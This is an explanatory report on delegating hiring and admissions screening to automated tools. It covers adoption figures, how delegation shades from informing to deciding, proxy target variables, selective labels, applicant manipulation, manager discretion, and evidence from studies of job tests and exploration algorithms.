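# Delegating hiring and admissions decisions to AI screening tools: misaligned objectives, loss of control and the evidence on outcomes

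## How automated screening works and which decisions it takes over

Automated screening is the use of software to score, rank, interview or reject applicants before, or instead of, review by a person. Employers use it in hiring, and some universities use it in admissions. The main reason is the number of applications. According to Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face*, an online posting by a large American company drew about 120 résumés in 2010 and closer to 250 by the early 2020s, while only four to six people reached a first interview. Graduate schemes can draw far more applications. In its *Key findings*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Applicants now also use generative AI to write and send applications, which increases the number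 further.

"Screening tool" covers all software used to screen applicants, from a yes/no question on a web form to a system that conducts spoken interviews. "Delegation" means using a tool for a step in selection that a person used to do, whether or not a person approves the result.

### The stages of selection and the software at each

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. A recruiter and a hiring manager usually share the work. The recruiter, often in a personnel department, finds applicants and draws up the shortlist of those who go on to the next stage run by people. The hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee, usually makes the final choice.

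Hiring starts with job design, when the hiring manager sets out the duties and requirements. A language model may now draft the job description and the scoring guide for interviews. This drafting can affect who is screened out, because later filters use the requirements. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that 72% of employers reused an old posting, or changed it only slightly, when they advertised jobs below graduate level. Requirements accumulate as postings are reused, and software then enforces all of them.

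In sourcing, recruiters advertise the post or approach people directly. Software writes and places advertisements and searches databases of profiles. Randstad (2025) found that 70% of German firms that use AI in recruiting use it to write job advertisements and 55% use it to place them. Neither task involves judging an applicant, so a firm that "uses AI in hiring" according to a survey may not use it to judge applicants.

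Most delegation happens at the screening stage, where tools work in quite different ways. The simplest apply fixed rules. The ICO found employers using "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically rejecting applicants who gave the wrong answer. Other rules apply to the résumé itself. Fuller and colleagues reported that, among employers whose systems ranked or filtered applicants, 48% filtered applicants for jobs below graduate level on employment gaps of more than six months. Such a rule treats a gap the same whether it was due to illness or idleness.

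Trained scores replace the fixed rule with a statistical model. Developers fit the model to past records, such as which people applied for which jobs and how employers responded, and the model then estimates how well a new résumé matches a vacancy. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces this development in a review of 40 representative works. Trained models depend less on exact wording than keyword search, which misses applicants who describe the right skill in other words. But the records seldom show whether a person who never applied for a job was unqualified, uninterested or unaware of the vacancy.

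Some employers also give applicants tests or games that measure personality, behaviour or skill. The hiring manager chooses the desired traits in advance, and the tool turns each applicant's results into a "fit" score. Language models, the newest addition, extract facts from résumés, summarise them, compare several applicants at once and write reasons for a ranking. Zhao and Wei warn that a model's output can be correctly formatted but factually wrong, and that a model asked to expand a thin résumé may add plausible but false details.

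In an AI interview, software may score a transcript or video recording, or conduct the conversation itself. The ICO found employers scoring answers for competence and analysing the language, tone and content of speech to predict personality, but it did not see any using video to detect emotion. The hiring manager usually still decides whether to make an offer.

A single agent can handle several of these stages. Zhao and Wei use "agent" to mean a system that keeps track of a case, uses tools such as a search engine or a database, and chooses its next step based on what it finds. A recruiting agent might clarify the requirements, search for people, compare them and draft a message to the best candidates. Some can also send the message, or move an applicant forward in the employer's records, without waiting for a person to approve it.

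### How many employers use these tools

Published figures for AI use in 2025 and 2026 run from under 20% to over 90%, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. SHRM, the American association for personnel professionals, surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in personnel work. (Its report gives the sample size as both 1,908 and 1,722.) Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in personnel work, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

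European figures are lower still. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a 2025 survey of German workplaces by the Weizenbaum Institute, found that 18% regularly used AI in personnel work and another 7% were piloting it. According to the European Union's data portal, data.europa.eu, only 20% of enterprises used AI for any purpose in 2025, so AI screening cannot be close to universal there. These figures may miss older filters, because a firm that rejects applicants by a fixed rule could truthfully answer that it uses no AI.

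The high figures tend to come from companies that sell help with résumés. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, based on an online survey of 1,000 American HR employees in March 2026, reports that 73% of employers said they use AI in hiring decisions. Resume Genius surveyed about 1,000 hiring managers for its 2026 report, and nearly 80% said they use AI. But CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* shows that only 19% said AI screens out some candidates under rules set by people, and 6% said it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In a British survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% said they automate rejections entirely, a result the ICO cites in *Meaningful human involvement*. The 6% and 37% figures are too far apart for either to be a firm estimate.

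The claim that "90% of employers" use algorithms to screen applicants goes back largely to Fuller and colleagues, who surveyed 2,275 senior leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020, all at organisations with 50 or more employees. More than 90% reportedly used a recruitment management system to initially filter or rank applicants (94% for jobs below graduate level, 92% for high-skilled ones), but only 63% of those surveyed had such a system. Both results can be right only if the 90% refers to employers that had a system, which would make the share of all surveyed employers just under 60%. The figure also counts ranking as well as rejecting, and it predates the language models that people now have in mind when they quote it. *Recruiting 'hidden workers' can help public administrators fill vacancies, improve productivity*, in American City & County,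 is one of the articles that repeated the figure without saying which employers it covered.

The claim that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use "algorithmic screening" has a similar history. Communications of the ACM attributes the figure to the Harvard team, but the Harvard report credits a company named Jobscan, which counted companies using applicant tracking systems. These systems organise applications and may or may not filter them. Resume Now's *AI & Hiring Trends 2025*, based on a survey of over 900 American hiring professionals, reported that 91% of employers use AI in hiring, but it counted employers even if they used AI only to schedule interviews.

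SHRM's 27% is probably the most usable figure for the United States, since it concerns organisations and a specific area of work, but it is still an unweighted panel result. It is less doubtful that the use of automation is growing. In a 2025 survey by the Institute of Student Employers, which the ICO quotes in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), 70% of employers expected to use more automation in recruitment over the next five years.

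### From informing to deciding

Knowing that an employer uses a tool says little about what the employer has handed over. Delegation comes in degrees.

| Degree | What the tool does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Extracts or summarises the contents of an application | Judging every applicant |
| Recommends | Attaches a score or a suggestion to each applicant | Accepting or refusing each suggestion |
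| Ranks | Puts the whole pool in order | Choosing how far down the list to read |
| Rejects | Removes applicants who fail a rule or miss a pass mark | Judging those who remain |
| Decides | Advances some applicants, rejects others and acts on the result | Setting the criteria beforehand and handling complaints |

A tool's sophistication does not determine its position in the table. Zhao and Wei code separately what a system can do, what its owner permits it to do, and how much authority it has over the employment decision. An AI interviewer may hold a whole conversation unaided while a person makes every hiring decision. A simple rule about six-month employment gaps can reject an application without human involvement.

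In practice, tools that rank applicants can end up rejecting them. The ICO describes an employer whose tool marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager can see every answer and has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator considers the software to have made the decision about the reds, even though a person clicked the button. In *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, it takes the same view of cases where managers interview the top of a ranked list and reject the rest without reading their applications.

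Employers often fail to notice that this has happened. The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025 and judged 16 of them likely to be making decisions by automation alone, according to the *Introduction* to its findings. Most of the employers it spoke to had thought this unlikely in their own case. The 37 do not represent employers in general, because the ICO chose firms that already looked likely to use such tools. *Recruitment rewired*, the summary of the same work, also says that the engagement was voluntary and not an audit. The exercise does show that an employer can sincerely describe a tool as decision support when it is in fact making the decisions.

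### One thousand applicants

Suppose an employer with two vacancies receives 1,000 applications, and 40 of the applicants would do the job well. Before a person gets involved, a screening tool rejects 900 applicants, including 12 of those 40. A recruiter interviews 20 of the remaining 100, and the hiring manager hires two.

The shortlist of 100 therefore contains 28 suitable people and 72 unsuitable ones. A random draw of 100 applications would have contained about four suitable people, so the tool has increased their share sevenfold. Its score has some validity, the term for how well a score tracks the qualifications or later performance it is supposed to measure. A tired recruiter working through 1,000 résumés might well have missed more than the 12 suitable people the tool rejected.

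The recruiter can see some of the tool's errors, because the 72 unsuitable people are on the shortlist and a careful reading or an interview may show that they don't fit the job. The recruiter can then override the tool, meaning decide against its recommendation. The recruiter's own omissions can also be checked. With 28 suitable people on the shortlist and 20 interviews, at least eight suitable people miss out, but their files are still available for a second look.

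To find the 12 applicants rejected by mistake, someone would have to open the rejected pile, where they make up one application in 75. A spot check of 50 rejected files would have about an even chance of missing all of them. The hiring manager, who meets at most 20 people, is even less likely to notice them. The employer won't discover the mistake later either, because it will learn how the two new employees perform but not how the other 998 applicants would have done (a gap in the data known as selective labels). If the two do well, everyone involved has reason to think that the tool works.

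Losing 12 of the 40 suitable applicants can matter to the employer because suitable applicants differ in quality. If the tool's errors fell at random among the 40, the chance that it rejected at least one of the best two would be slightly over half. If all 40 were equally good, the employer would lose little, since 28 would remain for two vacancies, and the harm would fall on the 12 who were rejected. Errors from fixed rules are not random, however. A rule against employment gaps removes people who have cared for a sick relative, and they are rejected again by every other employer with the same rule.

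People made the final decision in this example, choosing both new employees and rejecting 98 applicants, but the tool rejected 900, about nine-tenths of all rejections. As Zhao and Wei point out, even a perfect ranking of the shortlist cannot help a qualified person who is missing from it. Filtering out 90% of applicants is harsh but not absurd. In the 2020 survey by Fuller and colleagues, 78% of business leaders estimated that filtering removed half or more of the applicants for jobs below graduate level.

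People often propose a "human in the loop" as a safeguard: a person who reviews or approves the tool's recommendations. In the example, the recruiter reviews only the 100 shortlisted applicants, not the other 900. The recruiter is therefore more likely to override the tool by refusing a shortlisted applicant than by rescuing a rejected one, which would first require a reason to look through the rejections. A low override rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody checked its decisions.

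Decision-maker agency, meaning a person's real capacity to shape a decision, is what matters. It differs from formal authority, since a manager may have the right to reverse any rejection but never see one. It also differs from a feeling of control, since the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed claimed the final say even where AI had drawn up the material they judged by. The ICO uses a similar legal test, based on whether a person has real influence before the decision takes effect and the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

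### Three worries

Many screening tools produce a fit score, and "organisational fit" was among the criteria that employers in the 2020 survey had their systems use to rank or filter applicants. It is an open question whether such a score measures what hiring managers mean by cultural fit, the match between an applicant's values and ways of working and those of the organisation or team. A résumé contains little about this match, and hiring managers often believe they can judge it only in person, so one worry about delegation is that screening tools ignore it.

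Screening tools may also reduce contact between applicants, recruiters and hiring managers. The ICO found that employers tend to automate the early stages of hiring, before any human interaction, so a rejected applicant may never have dealt with a person. Recruiters who no longer read the whole pool may also have less to tell hiring managers about who is applying and which requirements are excluding good candidates. Fuller and colleagues thought that fixing job descriptions that list too many requirements would take more frequent and detailed conversations between recruiters and hiring managers. On the other hand, recruiters who spend less time on résumés have more time to talk, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

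The last worry is that people lose control of selection while still signing off on it. This could happen even with a tool of excellent validity, because a hiring manager might be unable to explain the shortlist or change it. Complete control would not guarantee that a recruiter chooses well, either.

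## Theory: why a screening score can pursue the wrong goal

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) separates two pieces of software that people often treat as one. The screener makes a prediction from an applicant's details. The trainer is the procedure that produces the screener, and its builders must choose which past cases to use, which outcome to predict and which details to use as predictors. Once they have made those choices, producing the screener is almost mechanical. A tool has a misaligned objective if its best-scoring applicants are not the ones the employer would want on reflection, and the cause is usually one of those choices.

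### Choosing a target variable

A screening tool's target variable is the outcome that developers build it to predict. Employers' records rarely contain the quality they want, so developers use a proxy, a measurable substitute for that quality. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer that wants personable sales staff. Personableness is hard to define and harder to measure, while sales figures are easy to monitor, so the employer may define a good employee as one with high predicted sales. The tool would then favour a pushy applicant over a considerate one if pushy people sell more. Passi and Barocas also spent six months with a company's data science team on a car loan project and saw how the available data shaped the question the team set out to answer.

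Tenure, or how long a worker stays in the job, is a common and often sensible target variable. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service work. The median worker stayed 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training, so early departures were expensive. Tenure was also recorded for everyone hired, while output per hour was available for only about a quarter. But when the firms' job test rated applicants green, yellow or red, those hired from each group differed in how long they stayed and hardly at all in how much they produced per hour.

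A tool that predicts tenure favours people who are likely to stay, including those with few other offers. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes Evolv, a company whose software estimated staff turnover. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of turnover. It stopped using distance because residential segregation links it to race, but other companies kept using it.

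If the target variable is the employer's own past hiring decisions, the tool favours people who resemble those whom recruiters chose before, whether or not the recruiters chose well. An employer that had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges would get a tool that marks such graduates down. Amazon abandoned a résumé tool with a similar fault. Even without prejudice, past decisions can be a poor guide if they were made in haste. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024) observes that algorithms often predict one thing "while hoping for another". For example, software may predict a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnosis when the hospital wants the radiologist's reflective judgment. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a study in which recruiters of software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. A tool that copied those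 recruiters perfectly would reproduce their hasty judgments.

Managers' ratings of existing staff seem closer to the goal because they concern work that people have actually done, but they are still human judgements. If managers rate disabled workers below colleagues who perform no better, a tool trained on those ratings will treat the difference as real and favour the kind of person managers rate highly. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on machine learning in medical selection, reports that studies in that field have often relied on supervisors' ratings and that there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor. Choosing between ratings and results can also change who benefits. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* cites research on financial analysts in which men's earnings forecasts were slightly more accurate on average, but women had better professional reputations.

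Some tools score how closely a résumé matches the job advertisement rather than predicting an outcome. Similar wording is weak evidence that a person can do the job, and Zhao and Wei use "qualification" only for evidence measured against job-related criteria. A similarity score favours applicants who use the employer's terms and meet every listed requirement, including any left over from old postings.

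The usual way of testing a tool won't reveal these faults. Developers hold back some past cases and check whether the tool predicts them correctly, but those cases use the same target variable. Passi and Barocas point out that if the labels are wrong in the same way in the training and test data, nobody can tell when the model is making mistakes. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) call the systematic gap between the outcome experts care about and its recorded proxy "target variable bias".

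A target variable can also be objectionable even when it is accurate and predictable. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enroll. By one account they quote, a university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one needy student into four smaller ones for wealthier students, who pay the rest of their fees, and earn an extra $240,000 over four years. The prediction may be excellent, but people object to using scholarships to raise money.

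### What the score leaves out

Even a well-chosen target variable covers only part of what an employer wants. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the example of police officers, some of whom are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with residents. A tool that predicts arrests will gradually fill the department with the first kind. Incomplete predictors cause a different problem. If an employer records which high school applicants attended but not how they did there, the tool can't identify strong students who went to weak schools.

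*Centralization vs Decentralization in Hiring and Admissions* (Fish, Sen and Ziani, 2025) formally models this kind of omission in PhD admissions. A central committee admits students from among those whose test scores clear a threshold. A professor's benefit from a student is αf + (1 − α)s, where f is the student's fit with the professor's research, s is the student's ability, and α is the weight on fit. Because the model treats fit and ability as independent, the admitted students are better than average in ability but only average in fit.

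The omission does more harm if skill and fit are negatively correlated. Suppose an applicant's value to an employer is V = 0.6X + 0.4F, where X is measured skill and F is fit. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is −0.2, so skilled applicants tend to fit slightly less well. The employer keeps the top 10%.

The top tenth of any normal distribution averages about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The variance of V is 0.36 + 0.16 − 0.096 = 0.424, so its standard deviation is about 0.65. An employer that could observe V and select the top tenth of applicants by it would raise average value by 1.755 × 0.65, or about 1.14.

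A tool that selects on X alone picks people whose skill averages 1.755. Their fit averages −0.2 × 1.755, or about −0.35, which is below the average for the whole pool. Their average value is 0.6 × 1.755 − 0.4 × 0.35, or about 0.91. The employer loses about a fifth of the possible gain by ignoring fit.

Using a person instead would not necessarily be better. Suppose a recruiter considers both skill and fit, but their ratings correlate only 0.5 with V. Selecting the top 10% on those ratings yields half of 1.14, or about 0.57. The table also includes two ways of combining the skill score with a recruiter's judgement. The figures are based on the assumptions that the recruiter's ratings correlate 0.5 with whatever the recruiter is rating, that the errors are unrelated to skill and fit, and that the employer weights the two sources optimally.

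| Basis for selecting the top 10% | Average V of those selected | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| V itself | 1.14 | 100% |
| Skill score and recruiter's rating of fit | 0.97 | 85% |
| Skill score and recruiter's overall rating | 0.94 | 82% |
| Skill score alone | 0.91 | 80% |
| Recruiter's overall rating alone | 0.57 | 50% |

The tool that ignores fit does better than the recruiter who considers everything, because the recruiter's errors reduce accuracy more than the tool's omission does. The recruiter's ratings would need a correlation of about 0.8 with V to match the tool. What a score leaves out therefore matters, but so does the accuracy of the alternative. The recruiter's overall rating adds little to the skill score, since much of it repeats what the score already contains. The same recruiter is more useful when rating only fit.

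These results depend on the invented numbers. If the tool measured skill badly, so that its score correlated only about 0.63 with X, its gain would also drop to 0.57. The weight of 0.4 on fit is invented too, and only data can show whether fit predicts performance at all.

### Selective labels

An employer has no performance records for the people it rejected, a problem known as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes a parallel in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. The people with recorded outcomes are not a random sample, because someone chose them, often for reasons that were not recorded.

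A tool trained on a firm's past hires tends to favour similar applicants. Barocas and Selbst describe a firm where a few older employees excel but have different credentials from the many younger employees who also do well. The tool is unlikely to give much weight to the older employees' credentials because it has few examples of them.

The direction of the error depends on how earlier managers chose. Suppose performance depends partly on qualities that show up in an interview but not in the records. A manager who is prejudiced against women hires men with above-average interviews, but hires women only if their interviews are at least one standard deviation above average. If interview quality is normally distributed, the hired men average about 0.80 standard deviations above the mean and the hired women about 1.53. A tool trained on later performance will favour women, because the women who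 were hired did better than men with similar records. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this result, which they call bias reversal. The more prejudiced the managers behind the data, the more the tool favours the group they were prejudiced against.

Now suppose the manager feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women with below-average interviews, a case that *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes. The hired women average −0.80 on interview quality, and the tool underrates every woman who applies later. A developer who sees only the performance of hired women and men cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the manager's selection.

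Bias reversal also needs an unbiased measure of performance. It disappears if developers train the tool on the hiring decisions themselves, or count everyone the firm turned down as a failure. Rambachan and Roth show that the tool inherits the managers' prejudice in both cases.

Selective labels also make it hard to tell how good a tool is. Among workers who had left the firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied, those with green scores had stayed only 12 days longer than those with yellow scores. But if managers hired yellow applicants only when they had other strengths, the difference would be larger among all applicants.

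Researchers have partial remedies. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Roughly, the tool cuts down the list of people a lenient decision-maker accepted until the acceptance rate matches a stricter colleague's, and researchers compare the outcomes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) relied on the nearly random assignment of bail cases to judges. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods for the same problem. Comparisons between lenient and strict recruiters, however, reveal little about applicants whom every recruiter rejects.

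### When applicants adapt

Applicants also learn or guess what raises their score. Some respond by acquiring the skill, which is good for the employer. Others change only how their application looks, which favours those with the time or advice to do it. In the skill-and-fit example, suppose the score is the sum of an applicant's skill and the gain from such changes, and that this gain varies as much as skill does but is unrelated to skill or fit. Selecting on the score then raises average value by about 0.65 instead of 0.91.

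*Testing under Information Manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2021) shows that an employer should not always raise the pass mark when candidates can improve their evidence. In the paper's model, a decision-maker announces a standard of evidence in advance, partly to discourage unsuitable candidates from improving their evidence and partly to encourage suitable ones to do so. If the announcement mainly affects unsuitable candidates, the standard should be harsher than usual when a candidate is probably unsuitable and softer when a candidate is probably suitable. If it mainly affects suitable candidates, the reverse holds.

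Employers see outcomes only for the people they hire, so part of the harm is hidden. An employer may notice that a new employee had made a weak application look strong, but it never learns about the honest applicant who lost the place. Retraining the tool may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this missing-outcome problem in settings where people also respond to the decision rule. In one of its simple cases, the rule accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on those records pushes the weight on that feature to the highest value the model allows, because the records contain nobody who lacked it.

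### How much discretion to give the manager

Economists treat delegation as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows things the principal doesn't. The formal theory goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1978 thesis. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, Holmström showed that the agent's discretion should grow as the agent's preferences get closer to the principal's.

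Hoffman and colleagues apply this idea to hiring managers who can overrule a job test. In their model, a manager's payoff from hiring an applicant is (1 − k)a + kb, where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager to the applicant, and k is the weight the manager gives to b. The manager also has private information about a, for example from an interview, and can't prove it to the firm. Letting the manager overrule the test allows the firm to benefit from that information but exposes it to the manager's bias. The case for discretion is therefore stronger when the manager's information is better and when k is smaller.

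The term b covers favouritism, such as a liking for people with the same hobbies, as well as honest mistakes, such as overconfidence in one's ability to read people. Managers may also have other goals. One might avoid hiring a future rival, like the manager who felt threatened by competent women, and another might want to save effort. In the model by Fish and colleagues, each extra application takes effort to review, which limits how many a professor reads. They find that leaving selection to individual professors can produce large disparities between groups of applicants, because professors have less reliable information about some groups than about others.

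In the model by Hoffman and colleagues, managers overrule the test more often if they are better informed, and also if they are more biased, so a firm can't tell from the number of overrides which kind of manager it has. The quality of the people they hire is more informative, because if managers were unbiased, those who made more exceptions would make better hires. Worse hires therefore point to bias or error. Hoffman and colleagues tested this prediction on the firms' hiring records.

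Apparent bias may also reflect a legitimate aim that the target variable omits. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues raise this possibility for judges, who may care about racial inequities or about violent crime in particular, while an algorithm predicts crime overall. Similarly, a manager who chooses a faster worker over one likely to stay longer has made a mistake only if tenure is what the firm wants.

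A firm can also allow limited discretion. It could cap the number of exceptions, or it could let the manager hire any set of applicants whose average test score is high enough. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) shows that the second rule is optimal under some conditions. If the required average is 70, a manager convinced by an applicant who scored 60 can hire that person along with someone who scored 80. Each low scorer limits whom else the manager can hire, so the manager has a reason to save exceptions for the applicants for whom the private evidence is strongest.

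The agent can also be a tool. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent with the same goals only if the principal "totally trusts" the agent. Total trust means that on learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the principal would expect the same. An employer that believed a tool's forecasts of tenure but doubted its forecasts of teamwork would not totally trust it, but could still sensibly delegate a decision that depended only on tenure.

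Correcting a misaligned objective by making a tool's criteria more like the hiring manager's can reduce diversity. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, find that the more closely the two sets of criteria agree, the less diverse the final hires are, even if the tool produces a gender-balanced shortlist and the manager is unbiased. Suppose women are a minority of applicants. To fill half the shortlist with women, the tool has to go further down its ranking of women than of men. A manager who uses the same criteria will rank many of those women last, but one who uses different criteria may not.

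### Forwarding some rejected applicants at random

Restricting the manager's discretion does not supply the missing information on rejected applicants. An employer can obtain some of it by adding a small random sample of rejected applicants to the shortlist. Recruiters should not know which applicants came from the sample, so that they judge everyone on the shortlist the same way. Because the sample is random, it represents all rejected applicants, including types the tool always rejects.

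In the earlier example, 12 of the 900 rejected applicants were suitable. Forwarding 45 of the 900 finds an average of 0.6 suitable people per round of hiring, and more than half of all rounds find none, so the employer has to pool the results of many rounds. Suppose it wants to know whether its tool wrongly rejects 12 or 24 suitable people per round. After five rounds, it would expect to have found three in the first case and six in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 20 rounds, it would expect to have found 12 or 24 in total, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. Pooling makes sense only if the tool and the type of job stay roughly the same throughout.

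The 45 extra applications add nearly half to the recruiter's pile of 100, and an employer that still has plenty of good applicants may see little reason to pay for reviewing them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that letting unsuitable people through, by contrast, leads to expensive interviews, and that employers' efforts to avoid these interviews may harm some groups more than others. A company with better information about men than about women can reduce its interviewing costs by rejecting more women, even without meaning to.

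Li and colleagues propose a more selective kind of exploration. Their algorithm ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances, so if two applicants have the same predicted chance, the one with the less certain prediction comes first. This directs interviews to the people from whom the firm can learn most. But those people aren't a representative sample of the applicants the tool rejects, so the firm can't simply scale up the results to estimate how many suitable applicants it is turning away.

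Random forwarding also does not fix a badly chosen target variable. If a recruiter interviews the 45 applicants, the employer learns only what the recruiter thinks of them. To find out how they would perform, the employer would have to hire some of them, and with two vacancies per round, hiring enough would take years.

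## Hiring records: overruled scores, untried applicants and AI-written applications

Hiring records can test some of this theory, because they show whom an employer hired, how each person scored and how long they stayed. Hoffman and colleagues got their records from a company that sells an online job test. The test covers computer skills, personality, cognitive skills and imagined situations at work. About 48% of applicants got the top rating, green, while 32% got yellow and 20% red. Hoffman and colleagues call the staff who could overrule these ratings "managers", but the test company calls them recruiters, and they were unlikely to supervise the workers they hired.

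### What the job test added

The 15 firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired where the test was already in use with workers hired where it was not, allowing for lasting differences between locations and for the month of hire. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because people hired later had less time to build up a long stay before the data ended, when about a fifth of all the workers were still in their jobs.

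With these adjustments, and others for local unemployment and trends at each location, the test lengthened the average stay by just over 25%. This estimate comes from the September 2017 revision of the study, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2018. The lower figure of about 15% in NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* comes from an early version. The revision also reports a gain of about 14% among workers who had already left, so the estimate depends on how one treats those who were still employed. The share of workers who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points.

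Firms that buy a test probably expect to gain from it, so other firms might gain less. The 25% figure also comes from comparing recruiters who had the test with recruiters who did not. None of the firms required its recruiters to follow the scores, so the figure does not measure what would happen if an employer let the test decide.

### When recruiters overruled the test

The study counts an "exception" whenever a recruiter hires a lower-scoring applicant and leaves a higher-scoring one without a job. A raw count would be unfair to a recruiter with many vacancies and few green applicants, who has to hire some yellows. The researchers therefore sorted applicants into pools, each made up of the people whom one recruiter was considering at one location in one month. For each pool they calculated

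exception rate = [Y₁ × G₀ + R₁ × (G₀ + Y₀)] ÷ M

where G, Y and R are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, 1 marks those who got a job and 0 marks those who did not. M is the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool, which a recruiter would reach by hiring all the reds first and then the yellows.

Suppose a pool has 10 greens, six yellows and four reds, and the recruiter hires three greens and two yellows. Each of the two yellows was hired ahead of seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions. The most possible with five hires is 70, from hiring all four reds and one yellow. The exception rate is therefore 14/70, or 20%, which is about the median in the data.

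The researchers averaged each recruiter's exception rate over all of that recruiter's pools (18 on average), so that one unusually weak batch of greens would have little effect. They then compared recruiters at the same location, adjusting for the month, the type of job, the size of the pool, the share of applicants hired and the mix of colours. After these adjustments, recruiters with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people whose stays were 6% shorter.

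A further check looks at applicants who were passed over one month but hired later, so the firm eventually learned how long they stayed. Greens passed over in favour of a red stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and yellows passed over in favour of a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over in favour of a yellow stayed only 4% longer than the yellows, and that estimate is too noisy to rely on. (The early version had larger gaps of 24%, 17% and 8%.) The case against overruling the test is therefore much stronger for red applicants than for yellow ones.

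Recruiters who made more exceptions do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. The researchers had data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. In that group, the workers these recruiters hired were, if anything, slightly slower, and the data rule out all but a tiny gain in speed.

The result still calls for caution, partly because the firms' data did not include job offers. A recruiter who hired a yellow after every green had declined would seem to have overruled the test. The main result holds in pools with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this misreading is less likely but still possible. The firms also did not assign discretion at random. Some recruiters used it more than others, and they may have differed in other ways.

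It is also unclear how far the result extends to other work. These employees did one simple task on their own, in jobs where early departures were expensive. A recruiter's impressions may be more useful when the job is complex or involves teamwork. Hoffman and colleagues cite research that found managers' discretion over performance management valuable in a high-skilled service profession.

The result is an average, so it does not show that every override was wrong. A recruiter who made ten exceptions, four of them excellent, could still end up with worse hires than a colleague who made two. A ban on exceptions would prevent the four good ones as well as the six bad ones, and the study gives employers no way to tell them apart in advance.

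### Job tests and minority applicants

An employer that relies more on a test may end up hiring fewer people from minority groups. David Autor and David Scarborough examined this risk in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), which follows the introduction of a job test in retail stores. They found no evidence that such tests harm minority applicants, according to the summary in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* by Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025). Autor and Scarborough also estimated that the test lengthened completed stays in the job by about 12%, close to the 14% that Hoffman and colleagues found on the same measure.

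This can be true even when minority applicants score lower on the test on average, because a test reduces a group's chances only if it puts the group at a greater disadvantage than the informal judgement it replaces. The finding is reassuring about the test in those stores, but it is little evidence about a tool that learns from an employer's own record of successful applicants.

### Giving a bonus to untried applicants

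Li and colleagues studied that kind of tool using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers built two algorithms to choose whom to interview and trained both on the people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017.

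The conventional algorithm ranks applicants by their estimated chance of success:

score = Ê[Y | X]

Here X stands for the applicant's recorded details, Y is 1 if the company would hire the applicant after an interview and 0 if it would not, and Ê is the estimate from past data. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = Ê[Y | X] + α × B(X), where B(X) = √[(X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄)]

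X̄ is the average of the applicants' details. V measures how much those details have varied among the people in the training data, and it grows as the data grow. The bonus is therefore large for an applicant who is unusual in a way the company has rarely tried. The researchers set α, the weight on the bonus, at 1.96, so that the score is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance.

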